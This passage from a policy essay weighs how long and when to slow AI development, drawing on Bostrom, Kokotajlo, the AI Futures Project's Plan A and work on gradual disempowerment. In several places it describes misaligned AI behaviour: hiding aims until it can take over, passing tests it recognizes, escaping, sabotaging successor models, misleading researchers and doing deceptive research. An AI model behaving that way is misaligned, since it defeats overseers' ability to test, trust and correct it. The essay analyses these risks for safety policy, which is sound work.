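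Under the model, people wouldn't postpone launch forever as long as safety work continues. The threshold for launching is a level of risk that doesn't change with the date, and the risk eventually falls to that level. This answers the worry that the people alive each year would repeat the calculation and decide to wait again.

### Learning from quiet years

Economists have a different argument for going slowly, which is that dangers become clearer with time. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will cause a disaster, but if it does, some industries that use it will be unable to switch back.

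In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that it is. If so, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology are stuck with it. The harm is between one and five times what an industry produces. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming. If $\mu$ is the probability they give it, then

$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = 0.25\,e^{-0.05t}$$

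The estimated risk falls from 20% to 13% after ten years without incident, and to 8% after 20. The best plan is to start with the least dangerous industries and speed up adoption as confidence grows. If the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, full adoption takes about 40 years.

If the technology adds 1.8 percentage points to growth, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities. And when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay hardly reduces them. Private firms would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

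This is a good formal case for slow adoption, but in the main model people learn at the same speed however many industries have switched to AI. Acemoglu and Lensman leave learning through use to later work. If a few hospitals tried AI and everyone else learned from their mistakes, the advice could reverse, because slow adoption would also slow learning. For example, if only a tenth of industries used AI, and so evidence arrived a tenth as fast, 20 quiet years would lower the estimate from 20% to about 18%, instead of to 8%.

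Neither kind of learning is reliable for misalignment. The calculation works because a disaster that was coming could have struck in any of the quiet years. But an AI that hides its aims until it is strong enough to win would produce the same quiet years as an aligned one. People would have no reason to lower their estimate, which would still be 20% after four decades. They would discover the misalignment only when the AI took over, too late for any industry to switch back.

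Using AI models reveals failures that the models hide badly or not at all, so a gradual release probably makes people better at handling the misbehavior they can see.

### The case for saving time until late

Safety work probably won't reduce risk at a constant rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress before AGI (roughly, AI that can do what people can across the board) exists, since researchers have to practice on weaker systems and guess what AGI will be like. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He expects a "safety windfall", with a few weeks or months of very rapid progress and then about a year of fast progress. Once the easy problems are solved, he expects progress to return to its earlier moderate pace for several years and then become very slow.

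Suppose, for illustration, that the risk starts at 50% and that $k$ is 2 for the first three months after the system exists, 0.7 for the following year and 0.1 after that. The risk falls to 30% after three months and 15% after 15 months. That is already below the 19% threshold for $k = 0.1$, so the best pause lasts 15 months. Waiting the same 15 months before the system existed, at $k = 0.1$, would have lowered the risk only to 44%.

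Weak institutions would lose much of the benefit. If companies again acted on half of the findings, the risk after 15 months would be 27% instead of 15%. Findings would arrive faster than ever just when companies had the strongest commercial reasons to launch.

Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In some versions of his model, the best plan is even to speed up development to get the benefits sooner.

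This relies on researchers being able to study the system before it can do much harm. Bostrom treats the risk as coming from the launch, but a dangerous model might escape, sabotage its successor or mislead the researchers while they were still testing it. If so, some of the risk arrives with the windfall, which makes hurrying toward it much less attractive. A company also needs enough time to use the windfall. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to work on safety, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up, but he notes that current leads are only a few months. A lead that short would cover the first burst and little of the year that follows.

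He also replaces the fixed launch date with a rule based on test results. In that version, nobody knows the system's risk, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. The chance of failing each test equals that risk. People launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Before any test, the average risk is 50%. Leaving aside the safety progress between tests, a single pass lowers it to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%.

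Evidence that strong would justify a long wait, but an AI that recognizes tests might pass them all, in which case passing would be very weak evidence of safety. The rule is still better than a fixed date because bad test results can extend the pause. It is also a safety benchmark, because once Bostrom's model is realistic enough to include testing, people decide when to launch the AI based on evidence about it, not on how well courts or labor markets have adjusted.

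The AI Futures Project also wants most of the extra time to come late, for the same reasons it argued against constant shares of computing power. It is confident that companies should slow down sharply by the time AI is so good at programming that they would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using it. In August, its members' median guesses for when that will happen ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some members thought slowing down sharply right away would be clearly good, while others thought it would be neutral or only slightly good.

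Its arguments for starting early are mostly about being able to slow down later. A government that waits may change its mind, or may still be arguing about whether AI has reached the threshold when AI passes the next one. An early, moderate slowdown would give inspectors practice, set a precedent, and give companies time to improve their security before their models are really worth stealing. All the members therefore supported trying a moderate slowdown immediately.

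Bostrom sees the opposite danger, that if a pause comes too early and nothing happens, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. Each view could be right about different policies. People would learn something from a six-month trial in which auditors check how companies use their computing power, even if the models were harmless. They would probably learn less from a long halt of the same models, which would cost far more.

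### Where safety costs the most

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that developers may face "safety taxes", the extra resources needed to make AI safe. Just as a safe car requires spending on seat belts and airbags, an aligned superintelligence may require developers to go slower than they otherwise could. The tax can be money or computing power, but it would often be time, for example because a safer design needs a longer training run.

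The tax probably varies with the AI's ability. A writer on AI strategy has argued that it peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. A system about as clever as a person has few ways to threaten all of humanity. It would struggle to build up power of its own or run a secret research lab, and a company that looked for a hidden saboteur would have a decent chance of finding one. By the time AI is vastly superhuman, somebody has probably worked out a good theory of how to build safe minds, because earlier systems were dangerous enough to make one necessary.

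In the period in between, AI is already dangerous and alignment theory is still poor. Capabilities research is also most likely to run ahead of safety research then, because researchers can most easily automate work when they can score the results, and it is easier to score whether a program is faster than whether an AI is safer.

The first part of this argument looks weaker after the July incident, in which a company overlooked a large and careless conspiracy for weeks. The last part is speculative because it assumes that people come through the middle period still able to finish the theory. Even so, the argument gives another reason to think that an extra month between human-level AI and strong superintelligence is worth more than an extra month today.

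### When an adaptation benchmark would slow AI down

An even speed limit, like the 2023 proposal to cap the growth of training runs, would spread the extra time across all generations of AI. To see the downside, suppose there are five more generations and ten years of delay to divide among them. Without any delay, the risk of takeover is 1% for each of the first three generations and 30% for each of the last two. Each year of delay spent on a generation reduces its risk at a rate of $k = 0.4$.

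| How people spend ten years of delay | Total risk of takeover |
|---|---|
| No delay | 52% |
| All on the first three generations | 51% |
| Two years on each generation | 26% |
| Five years on each of the last two | 11% |

These figures exaggerate the difference because they leave out what researchers learn about one generation that helps with the next. Counting those lessons would make early years worth more. Still, the same ten years can remove most of the risk or almost none of it.

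A broad adaptation benchmark would slow AI whenever society was struggling most. That might be fairly early, since models can disrupt hiring, schools and courts long before they could take over anything. A government might then run out of patience for slowing AI after the first three generations of models. By the time the dangerous models arrived, the public might be used to AI and tired of delays.

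A pause to let society adapt could also, by luck, come at a good time for alignment. AI that can do most office work may arrive shortly before AI that can outthink its supervisors. If a country held AI at the office-work level until workers had found new jobs or new incomes, it would be stopping close to where Kokotajlo wants to stop. Alignment researchers could use those years, with very capable AI to help them.

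But a rule based on protecting jobs would no longer hold AI back once AI had taken nearly all of them, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, because there would be hardly any labor market left to protect. The next step would be superintelligence, and the rule would allow it no matter how little anyone knew about its aims.

The narrow version, in which AI development waits for auditors and people with the power to stop it, would delay AI when the extra time is much more useful. More capable models are harder to assess, so the waits would tend to get longer as the danger grew.

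### How long alignment might take

After the July incident, OpenAI found out what had gone wrong, changed its training and restarted within six weeks. 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo whether a few months might therefore be enough, with companies continuing to fix problems as they appear. He doubts it for several reasons.

Kokotajlo's main argument is that some failures are hidden, so researchers can't simply test for them, fix them and test again. He also expects halts and restarts, which could turn months into years because several new designs may come between today's models and superintelligence, each with several training runs. Safety taxes add more time. He also finds the idea that three months would be enough absurd on its face, because making a mind that is smarter than its makers and shares their values is a deep unsolved problem, and most things take longer than three months.

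The last point is a joke, but it puts the burden of proof on people who expect a few months to be enough. It doesn't show how long the work will take. Still, they need a reason to think this problem is unusually quick to solve, and the best candidate is that AI will do the research.

Kokotajlo thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and that a decade probably wouldn't be enough if people did it alone. He finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers of human ability, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could finish in a few years. In three years, each of them would do 300 years' worth of human thinking.

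That makes his estimate very sensitive to whether the AIs doing the research are honest. If they are, they can get an enormous amount done during takeoff, but otherwise they could spend their 300 years on research that looks helpful and leaves people worse off. Developers therefore have to solve a smaller alignment problem, mostly with human researchers, before they can safely rely on the large speedup. Nobody has a good estimate of how long that takes, and Kokotajlo doesn't expect people to get enough time for the whole problem.

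AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that roughly two-thirds of alignment researchers seem to support pausing or slowing AI development. The same researchers generally rejected the idea that improving AI and aligning it are incompatible goals, which fits the hope that better models can help with safety. But the support for a slowdown doesn't show how long it should last, because a researcher who thinks six months would be plenty and one who wants 30 years could give the same answer.

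A useful survey would ask how likely alignment is to succeed after no delay and after delays of one, five and 20 years, but nobody seems to have published one. A supporter of the AI Futures Project's plan wrote in an online debate that such a survey was under way among the thinkers its organizers most respected on the question. The results would be interesting, but the sample wouldn't be neutral, because people choose whom they respect partly by whom they agree with.

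For now, we can only work from existing guesses. In the AI Futures Project's example, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% risk, and careful use of about a year of American lead time cuts it to 40%. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15% even if his international plan, with its decade of slower progress, goes ahead. Together, these two guesses suggest that the first extra year removes almost half of the risk, and that each of the next nine removes about a tenth of what remains. Greenblatt is more hopeful, and put takeover risk at 7% with about ten years of lead time.

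That is a crude reading. The long plan also brings open research and international inspections, so the extra time doesn't explain the whole drop in risk, and the 15% includes catastrophes other than misalignment. The decade is also worth having only if the agreement lasts. But the pattern resembles Bostrom's, with a burst of progress followed by a long, slower stretch. With these rates, his threshold gives a best wait of about eight years, when the risk at launch would be about 18%. On these guesses, a few months would be far too short even for people who cared only about how long they themselves would live.

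## Whether social disruption weakens control of AI

A wait of eight or ten years lowers the risk from AI only if governments maintain it that long. Inspectors and treaty negotiators work for governments, and a government whose voters have just lost their jobs may fall, or may have little attention left for AI safety. Disruption could therefore weaken control of AI, although people who object to the adaptation benchmark usually treat disruption as a separate problem, which society can deal with once AI is under control.

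Turmoil could raise the chance that a dangerous model gets through, which the earlier formula gives as $q(1-ea)$. In the earlier example, evaluators noticed 90% of dangerous models, officials acted on 90% of the warnings, and the chance was about 6%. If turmoil means that officials act on only half of the warnings, the chance rises to 16.5%, even though the model and the tests are the same. Turmoil could also lower the chance, if frightened voters make officials quicker to act.

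### Growth of 85% a year during a slowdown

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, is a good test because safety sets the pace of AI in the plan, and society still changes far faster than ever before. In the plan, an agreement between the US and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement.

The agreement starts in 2029 with a complete pause of about six months, while engineers set up ways to check that both sides are complying. AI development then continues cautiously until the long halt at the level of top human experts. Each country regulates its own companies, which have to publish how they train their models so that other governments and outside scientists can see what they are doing.

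Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the economy would still grow very fast because a workforce of AIs and robots could double once or twice a year as factories make more chips and machines. A human workforce grows by a couple of percent a year at most. Once artificial workers outnumber human ones, the whole economy grows roughly as fast as the artificial workforce. In the scenario, growth reaches 85% a year in 2032–33, which is as much growth in one year as 31 years at 2% would bring. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have paid work, compared with around half today.

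Many critics find these figures far too high. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks they are optimistic but not crazy, and that the plan would still make sense with much slower growth. Slower growth would also be easier on institutions, so the scenario as written is a severe test of whether they could cope.

The project puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at only 5–20%. Kokotajlo compares the 15% risk of catastrophe that would remain under such a plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives.

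### What the plan offers people who lose their jobs

Governments in the scenario pay their citizens a dividend from what companies spend on permits for computing power and robots. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says each American gets $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million a year by 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

That is a 64-fold rise in two years, while an economy that doubles every year grows only fourfold in that time. The dividend could rise so fast only if the government took a rapidly growing share of output, or if the price adjustment accounted for much of the increase. But even a tenth of the 2035 payment would make most people rich by today's standards, so the plan doesn't depend on the exact figure.

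Money is an easier problem than the confusion and political change. Kokotajlo expects the period to be "very bewildering and scary". He thinks existing political factions would break up and new ones would form around issues that nobody argues about today. AI assistants could help people follow events, but people would still think and change their minds at human speed.

The plan would use better information to reduce this confusion. AI forecasters would tell voters and politicians where each policy was likely to lead. AI auditors could search private data to answer one narrow question, such as whether someone is a terrorist, and then delete themselves. In the plan, reliable lie detectors arrive in the mid-2030s, and voters press candidates to take tests about what they have done and intend to do.

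Kokotajlo admits that lie detectors could also make things much worse. A ruler could use them to find and remove every official who might blow the whistle. Kokotajlo would still allow them, because under a ban, only secret government projects might have them. Lie detectors could therefore strengthen or weaken oversight, depending on whether courts and voters still had power over the government when the technology arrived.

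Alexander calls the AI forecasters the plan's "excuse" for where the political will comes from. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political transformation the policy needs. Mowshowitz replies that politics often looks hopeless until it suddenly changes. In January 2020, hardly anyone expected governments to keep people at home for months and hand out trillions in cash.

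A crisis can make drastic policies possible, as Mowshowitz argues. But most pandemic restrictions ended within two or three years, while Plan A's restrictions would have to last for more than ten, through changes much stranger than a lockdown.

### How long the agreement could last

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, reports that another author puts the chance of the deal breaking down or degrading badly within ten years at about 50%. The post adds a risk of around 20% that a secret project overtakes the deal's participants, or gets close enough to force everyone to act.

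A 50% risk of breakdown over ten years would be about 6.7% a year if the risk were constant. The agreement would then have a 25% chance of lasting 20 years and a 3% chance of lasting 50. Kokotajlo thinks the risk could fall over time, because if the agreement broke down, the countries would have to destroy the data centers they had built since it began, so they would have more to lose each year.

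The US presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 both come before the plan is finished. The first takes place as growth reaches 85%, and the second as paid work almost disappears. A candidate could easily blame the agreement for either, or promise to abandon it and get the benefits of superintelligence sooner.

Something like this happened in the AI Futures Project's role-playing exercises. The group has run about 100 of them, and about ten began with the US and China already willing to make a deal. In one of those, governments cut the computing power available for AI development but didn't make companies open up their research. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment made little progress. After a couple of years a new administration lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks this sort of thing happened roughly twice.

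Games can't show how likely a failure is, especially when the players know the designers' views. They are better at revealing failures that planners have overlooked. In this game, the slowdown failed because it had achieved too little by the time the government changed, which didn't require anyone to cheat on the treaty or lose a war.

Turmoil could also take away much of a slowdown's benefit without ending it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments run a ten-year slowdown well, 50% if they only impose a crude cap on computing power for the same ten years, and 20% if there is no slowdown. These are guesses, but they imply that the crude cap would lose 60% of the benefit of a well-run slowdown. A distracted government might keep a simple cap in force while losing the experts who could tell safety research from capabilities research.

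Rapid growth would also strain the deal. Alexander gives the example of the US growing by 150% a year and China by 100%. After ten years, the US economy would be more than nine times larger relative to China's than it was at the start, since $(2.5/2)^{10} \approx 9.3$. China would then have a good reason to leave the deal while it still could. The plan therefore caps growth and confines AI-driven industry to special zones that all sides can inspect.

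Past treaties are weaker evidence about the effects of social disruption. Alexander points out that the START agreements on nuclear weapons held for decades before being suspended in 2023 and expiring in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. These cases show that agreements between rivals decay, but neither failed because a new technology had put most people out of work.

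Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is more likely to end badly because regulators approve a dangerous AI by mistake than because of a breakdown. He thinks this mistake is most likely in the early years, while regulators are still learning, which would be before most people had lost their jobs. A calm society with inexperienced regulators would face this danger too.

### Reasons not to go more slowly

Alexander's main objection to going slower to reduce any strain from 85% growth is that treaties decay, so an agreement that does nothing for fifty years will probably collapse and leave everyone where they started.

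His next reason concerns hidden computing power. The project thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, mostly because large data centers are hard to hide. Alexander assumes that a country secretly keeps the other 1.5% and uses it to develop military AI. The project calculates that the country would need more than a decade to get a decisive advantage. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports a lower median estimate, that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power.

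Hardware and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous model that needs a huge data center today may one day need only a university's computers. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips today. If algorithms become six times as efficient every year, the highest of the earlier estimates, the same run would need about 13 chips after five years. At the lowest estimate, 1.9 times as efficient every year, it would still need about 4,000. Plan A includes efforts to slow this progress, but nobody knows how well they would work.

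In a discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that the plan makes this problem worse by requiring companies to publish their research. The critic would make it a crime to spread new AI methods, as governments have done with military radar. Kokotajlo answered that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases.

Estimates in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* show how hard this tradeoff is.

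| How governments treat AI research | Share of AI progress that secret projects could use | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish nearly all training code and methods | 38% | 90% |
| Selected auditors see everything and publish filtered reports | 24% | 40% |
| Auditors see everything and reveal almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The first option gives society the best chance of noticing a bad decision by regulators, but it also helps cheats the most. The paper accepts this drawback, relying on algorithms improving slowly and on secret projects being too small to use much of what they learn.

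Other people would stop altogether. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose banning dangerous AI research and checking compliance in several ways. They think this would be technically sufficient if governments did it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They also say the political will doesn't exist yet.

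Nate Soares also prefers a full stop. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares says that people working on alignment with AI's help will probably arrive at wrong answers and push ahead anyway. He doesn't think trying Plan A would necessarily be fatal, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop.

A full stop would disrupt society much less, which Kokotajlo counts as an advantage. But he thinks even if AI never improved again, people would spend 20 years finding uses for today's models, with an effect comparable to the internet's. He prefers Plan A mainly because he doubts a long stop would last, and says he might change his mind if he became convinced agreements could hold for decades.

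A simple model shows when disruption would be a reason to slow down. Let $v$ be the pace of AI, with $v=1$ for Plan A, so that the work takes $10/v$ years. Suppose the yearly risk of collapse has a fixed part $b$ from ordinary politics and a part $s v^k$ from disruption, where $k$ says how steeply the strain rises with the pace. The chance that the agreement lasts is then

$$\exp\left[-\frac{10}{v}\left(b+s v^k\right)\right]$$

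Setting $b$ and $s$ to 3.5% each gives about 50% at Plan A's pace, in line with the authors' estimate. The even split between $b$ and $s$ is a guess.

| Pace of AI | Twice the pace brings twice the yearly strain ($k=1$) | Twice the pace brings four times the strain ($k=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Half as fast as Plan A | 35% | 42% |
| Plan A | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as fast as Plan A | 59% | 42% |

If strain rises only in proportion to the pace, a slower schedule spreads the same total strain over more years and exposes the agreement to more elections. Disruption is a reason to slow down only if doubling the pace more than doubles the strain. That seems likely at some point, since people can usually manage one career change in ten years but can't manage one every two years. But even in the last column, halving Plan A's pace makes collapse more likely, because the agreement has to survive twenty years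 of ordinary politics. Nobody has measured $k$, and the model leaves out whether researchers finish the alignment work in time.

Kokotajlo would adjust the pace as he went. He would pause for longer if alignment was going badly, or if life had become too chaotic and people were very frightened. He would go faster if the evidence for alignment was strong and the next government had already said it would end the pause. In his plan, society's ability to cope affects the pace, but it can't make up for a lack of evidence that the AI is safe.

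### Losing control without a takeover

So far, "loss of control" has meant that people can't stop a particular AI system or group of systems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could also lose control gradually, without any AI seizing power.

Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could end this dependence on people. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them, so each company has a reason to automate even if its managers dislike where this leads. Wealth then moves to the owners of AI systems, who can lobby for laws that favor them. AI also produces more of the news and entertainment that shape what people want. A government that gets its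 revenue from AI companies and its security from machines can ignore its citizens with few consequences.

Each change makes the next one easier, and the usual ways of resisting stop working. In Plan A, for example, a general strike in 2037 could involve only 8% of Americans. Kokotajlo similarly worries that job loss will make governments care less about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". Mowshowitz expects competition to put AIs in charge unless people coordinate to steer events, and calls this the good version because no AI has to trick anyone or use force.

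This scenario is a serious problem for a safety benchmark that tests one model at a time. Every AI in it could do exactly what its owner wants and pass a fair test for hidden aims, but people as a whole would still lose control because the owners and officials giving the orders would no longer need everyone else.

One objection is that people with honest AI advisers would see the danger and ask how to avoid it. That would help, but ignorance is only part of the problem. A manager may know that automation is weakening democracy and still automate because a rival will. A government could change the rules for all companies at once, but only while it still answered to voters, so good advice is most useful before people lose their power.

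People can also have political power without a job. Pensioners don't work, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that a permanent underclass couldn't last in a democracy, because the government would have to respond to a majority of voters in economic pain.

That reply is strong as long as the democracy survives, but Barak isn't sure it will. AI agents wouldn't leak documents or resign if a government told them to go after its opponents, and legislatures and courts have been slower than the executive to adopt AI. Pensioners also have allies that a jobless population might lack, since most workers and soldiers have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

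Timing may also be a problem for the gradual disempowerment argument, which is most plausible if AI can replace nearly everyone and then remains at about that level for years. If superintelligence arrives in two years, a sudden takeover could happen long before people gradually lose power. If AI spreads slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, people have decades to notice and change the rules.

Plan A would create that situation on purpose, because during its halt AI would have years to replace people everywhere outside alignment research. The plan's dividend, open research and many competing AI companies are meant to protect people. These protections have nothing to do with whether a model has hidden aims, but without them the halt could lower the risk of losing control to a misaligned AI while raising the risk of losing it through social disruption.

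The evidence for gradual disempowerment is mostly an argument about incentives. Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison, because some of their governments are funded by oil and answer less to their citizens than governments that depend on taxes. Norway remained a democracy after finding oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions. If the comparison holds, legal and political protections should be in place before AI does most of the work. This is a good argument for adapting institutions first, but a much weaker one for waiting until every displaced worker has found a new career.

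At the end of Plan A, in 2040, governments deliberately give AIs the final say over the most dangerous decisions, once researchers are very confident that the AIs are aligned. Elected leaders continue to make policy, but if someone staged a coup and ordered a nuclear launch, the AIs would refuse. Richard Ngo, who criticized drafts of the plan, wants a slower handover, and Mowshowitz says that he and the authors would prefer one too. Slow public adjustment matters here even if alignment succeeds, because people can't agree to a transfer of power they haven't had time to understand.

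### When disruption leads to more oversight

Disruption can also create the political will needed for safety rules. Barak notes that fear or dislike of AI is one of the few things that unite American voters across party lines. In Plan A, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and candidates compete to offer the boldest response.

Whether this would happen fast enough is less clear. Barak contrasts the quick response to COVID-19 with the slow response to climate change, and so doesn't assume that a pause would help society adapt. The response to job losses could resemble either. Sudden mass layoffs might bring emergency laws within weeks, while hiring could decline slowly for years as people argued about the cause.

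The events of 2026 are some evidence that alarming news leads to proposals, such as the AI Kill Switch Act and the state lawmakers' call for a pacing agreement, though not yet to federal law. But these politicians were reacting to security failures, and fear of cyberattacks prompted the June order against Fable 5. None of this shows that job losses make voters or politicians demand better control of AI.

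The opposite claim, that job losses will weaken control, is just as speculative. Barak describes one way this could happen. People blame AI for unemployment, and their anger slows the construction of data centers. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government panics and keeps all new models from the public, leaving the most capable AI available only to the companies' own researchers and the security services. China starts its own secret program, and eventually one side thinks it is far enough ahead to strike first.

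No single step in this story is far-fetched, but so many steps are unlikely to all happen as written. The most plausible part is that a frightened government might restrict public access to AI while letting research continue in secret. The public would feel safer, but outsiders would find it harder to notice a misaligned model.

Anger about jobs could also lead politicians to choose the simplest remedy over the most useful one. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expected candidates to make bigger and bigger promises until one promised a government takeover of the AI companies. A takeover could end the race between American companies, but it would also put the most capable models under one president's control. Inspectors might also find it harder to criticize their own government than a private company.

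Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests making alarm more useful by having people who disagree about AI decide in advance which events would make them all more open to a slowdown. His examples, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, include extreme pandemics and unemployment above 25%. Skeptics could accept this because they don't expect the events to happen, and so could worried people, who do expect them.

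Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since people have already rushed past many things they once called red lines. Choosing the right events is hard too. Unemployment might reach 25% only after AI companies had built something they couldn't control, or might never reach it. For misalignment, a better trigger would be an AI breaking out of its test environment, and that could happen while nearly everyone still had a job.
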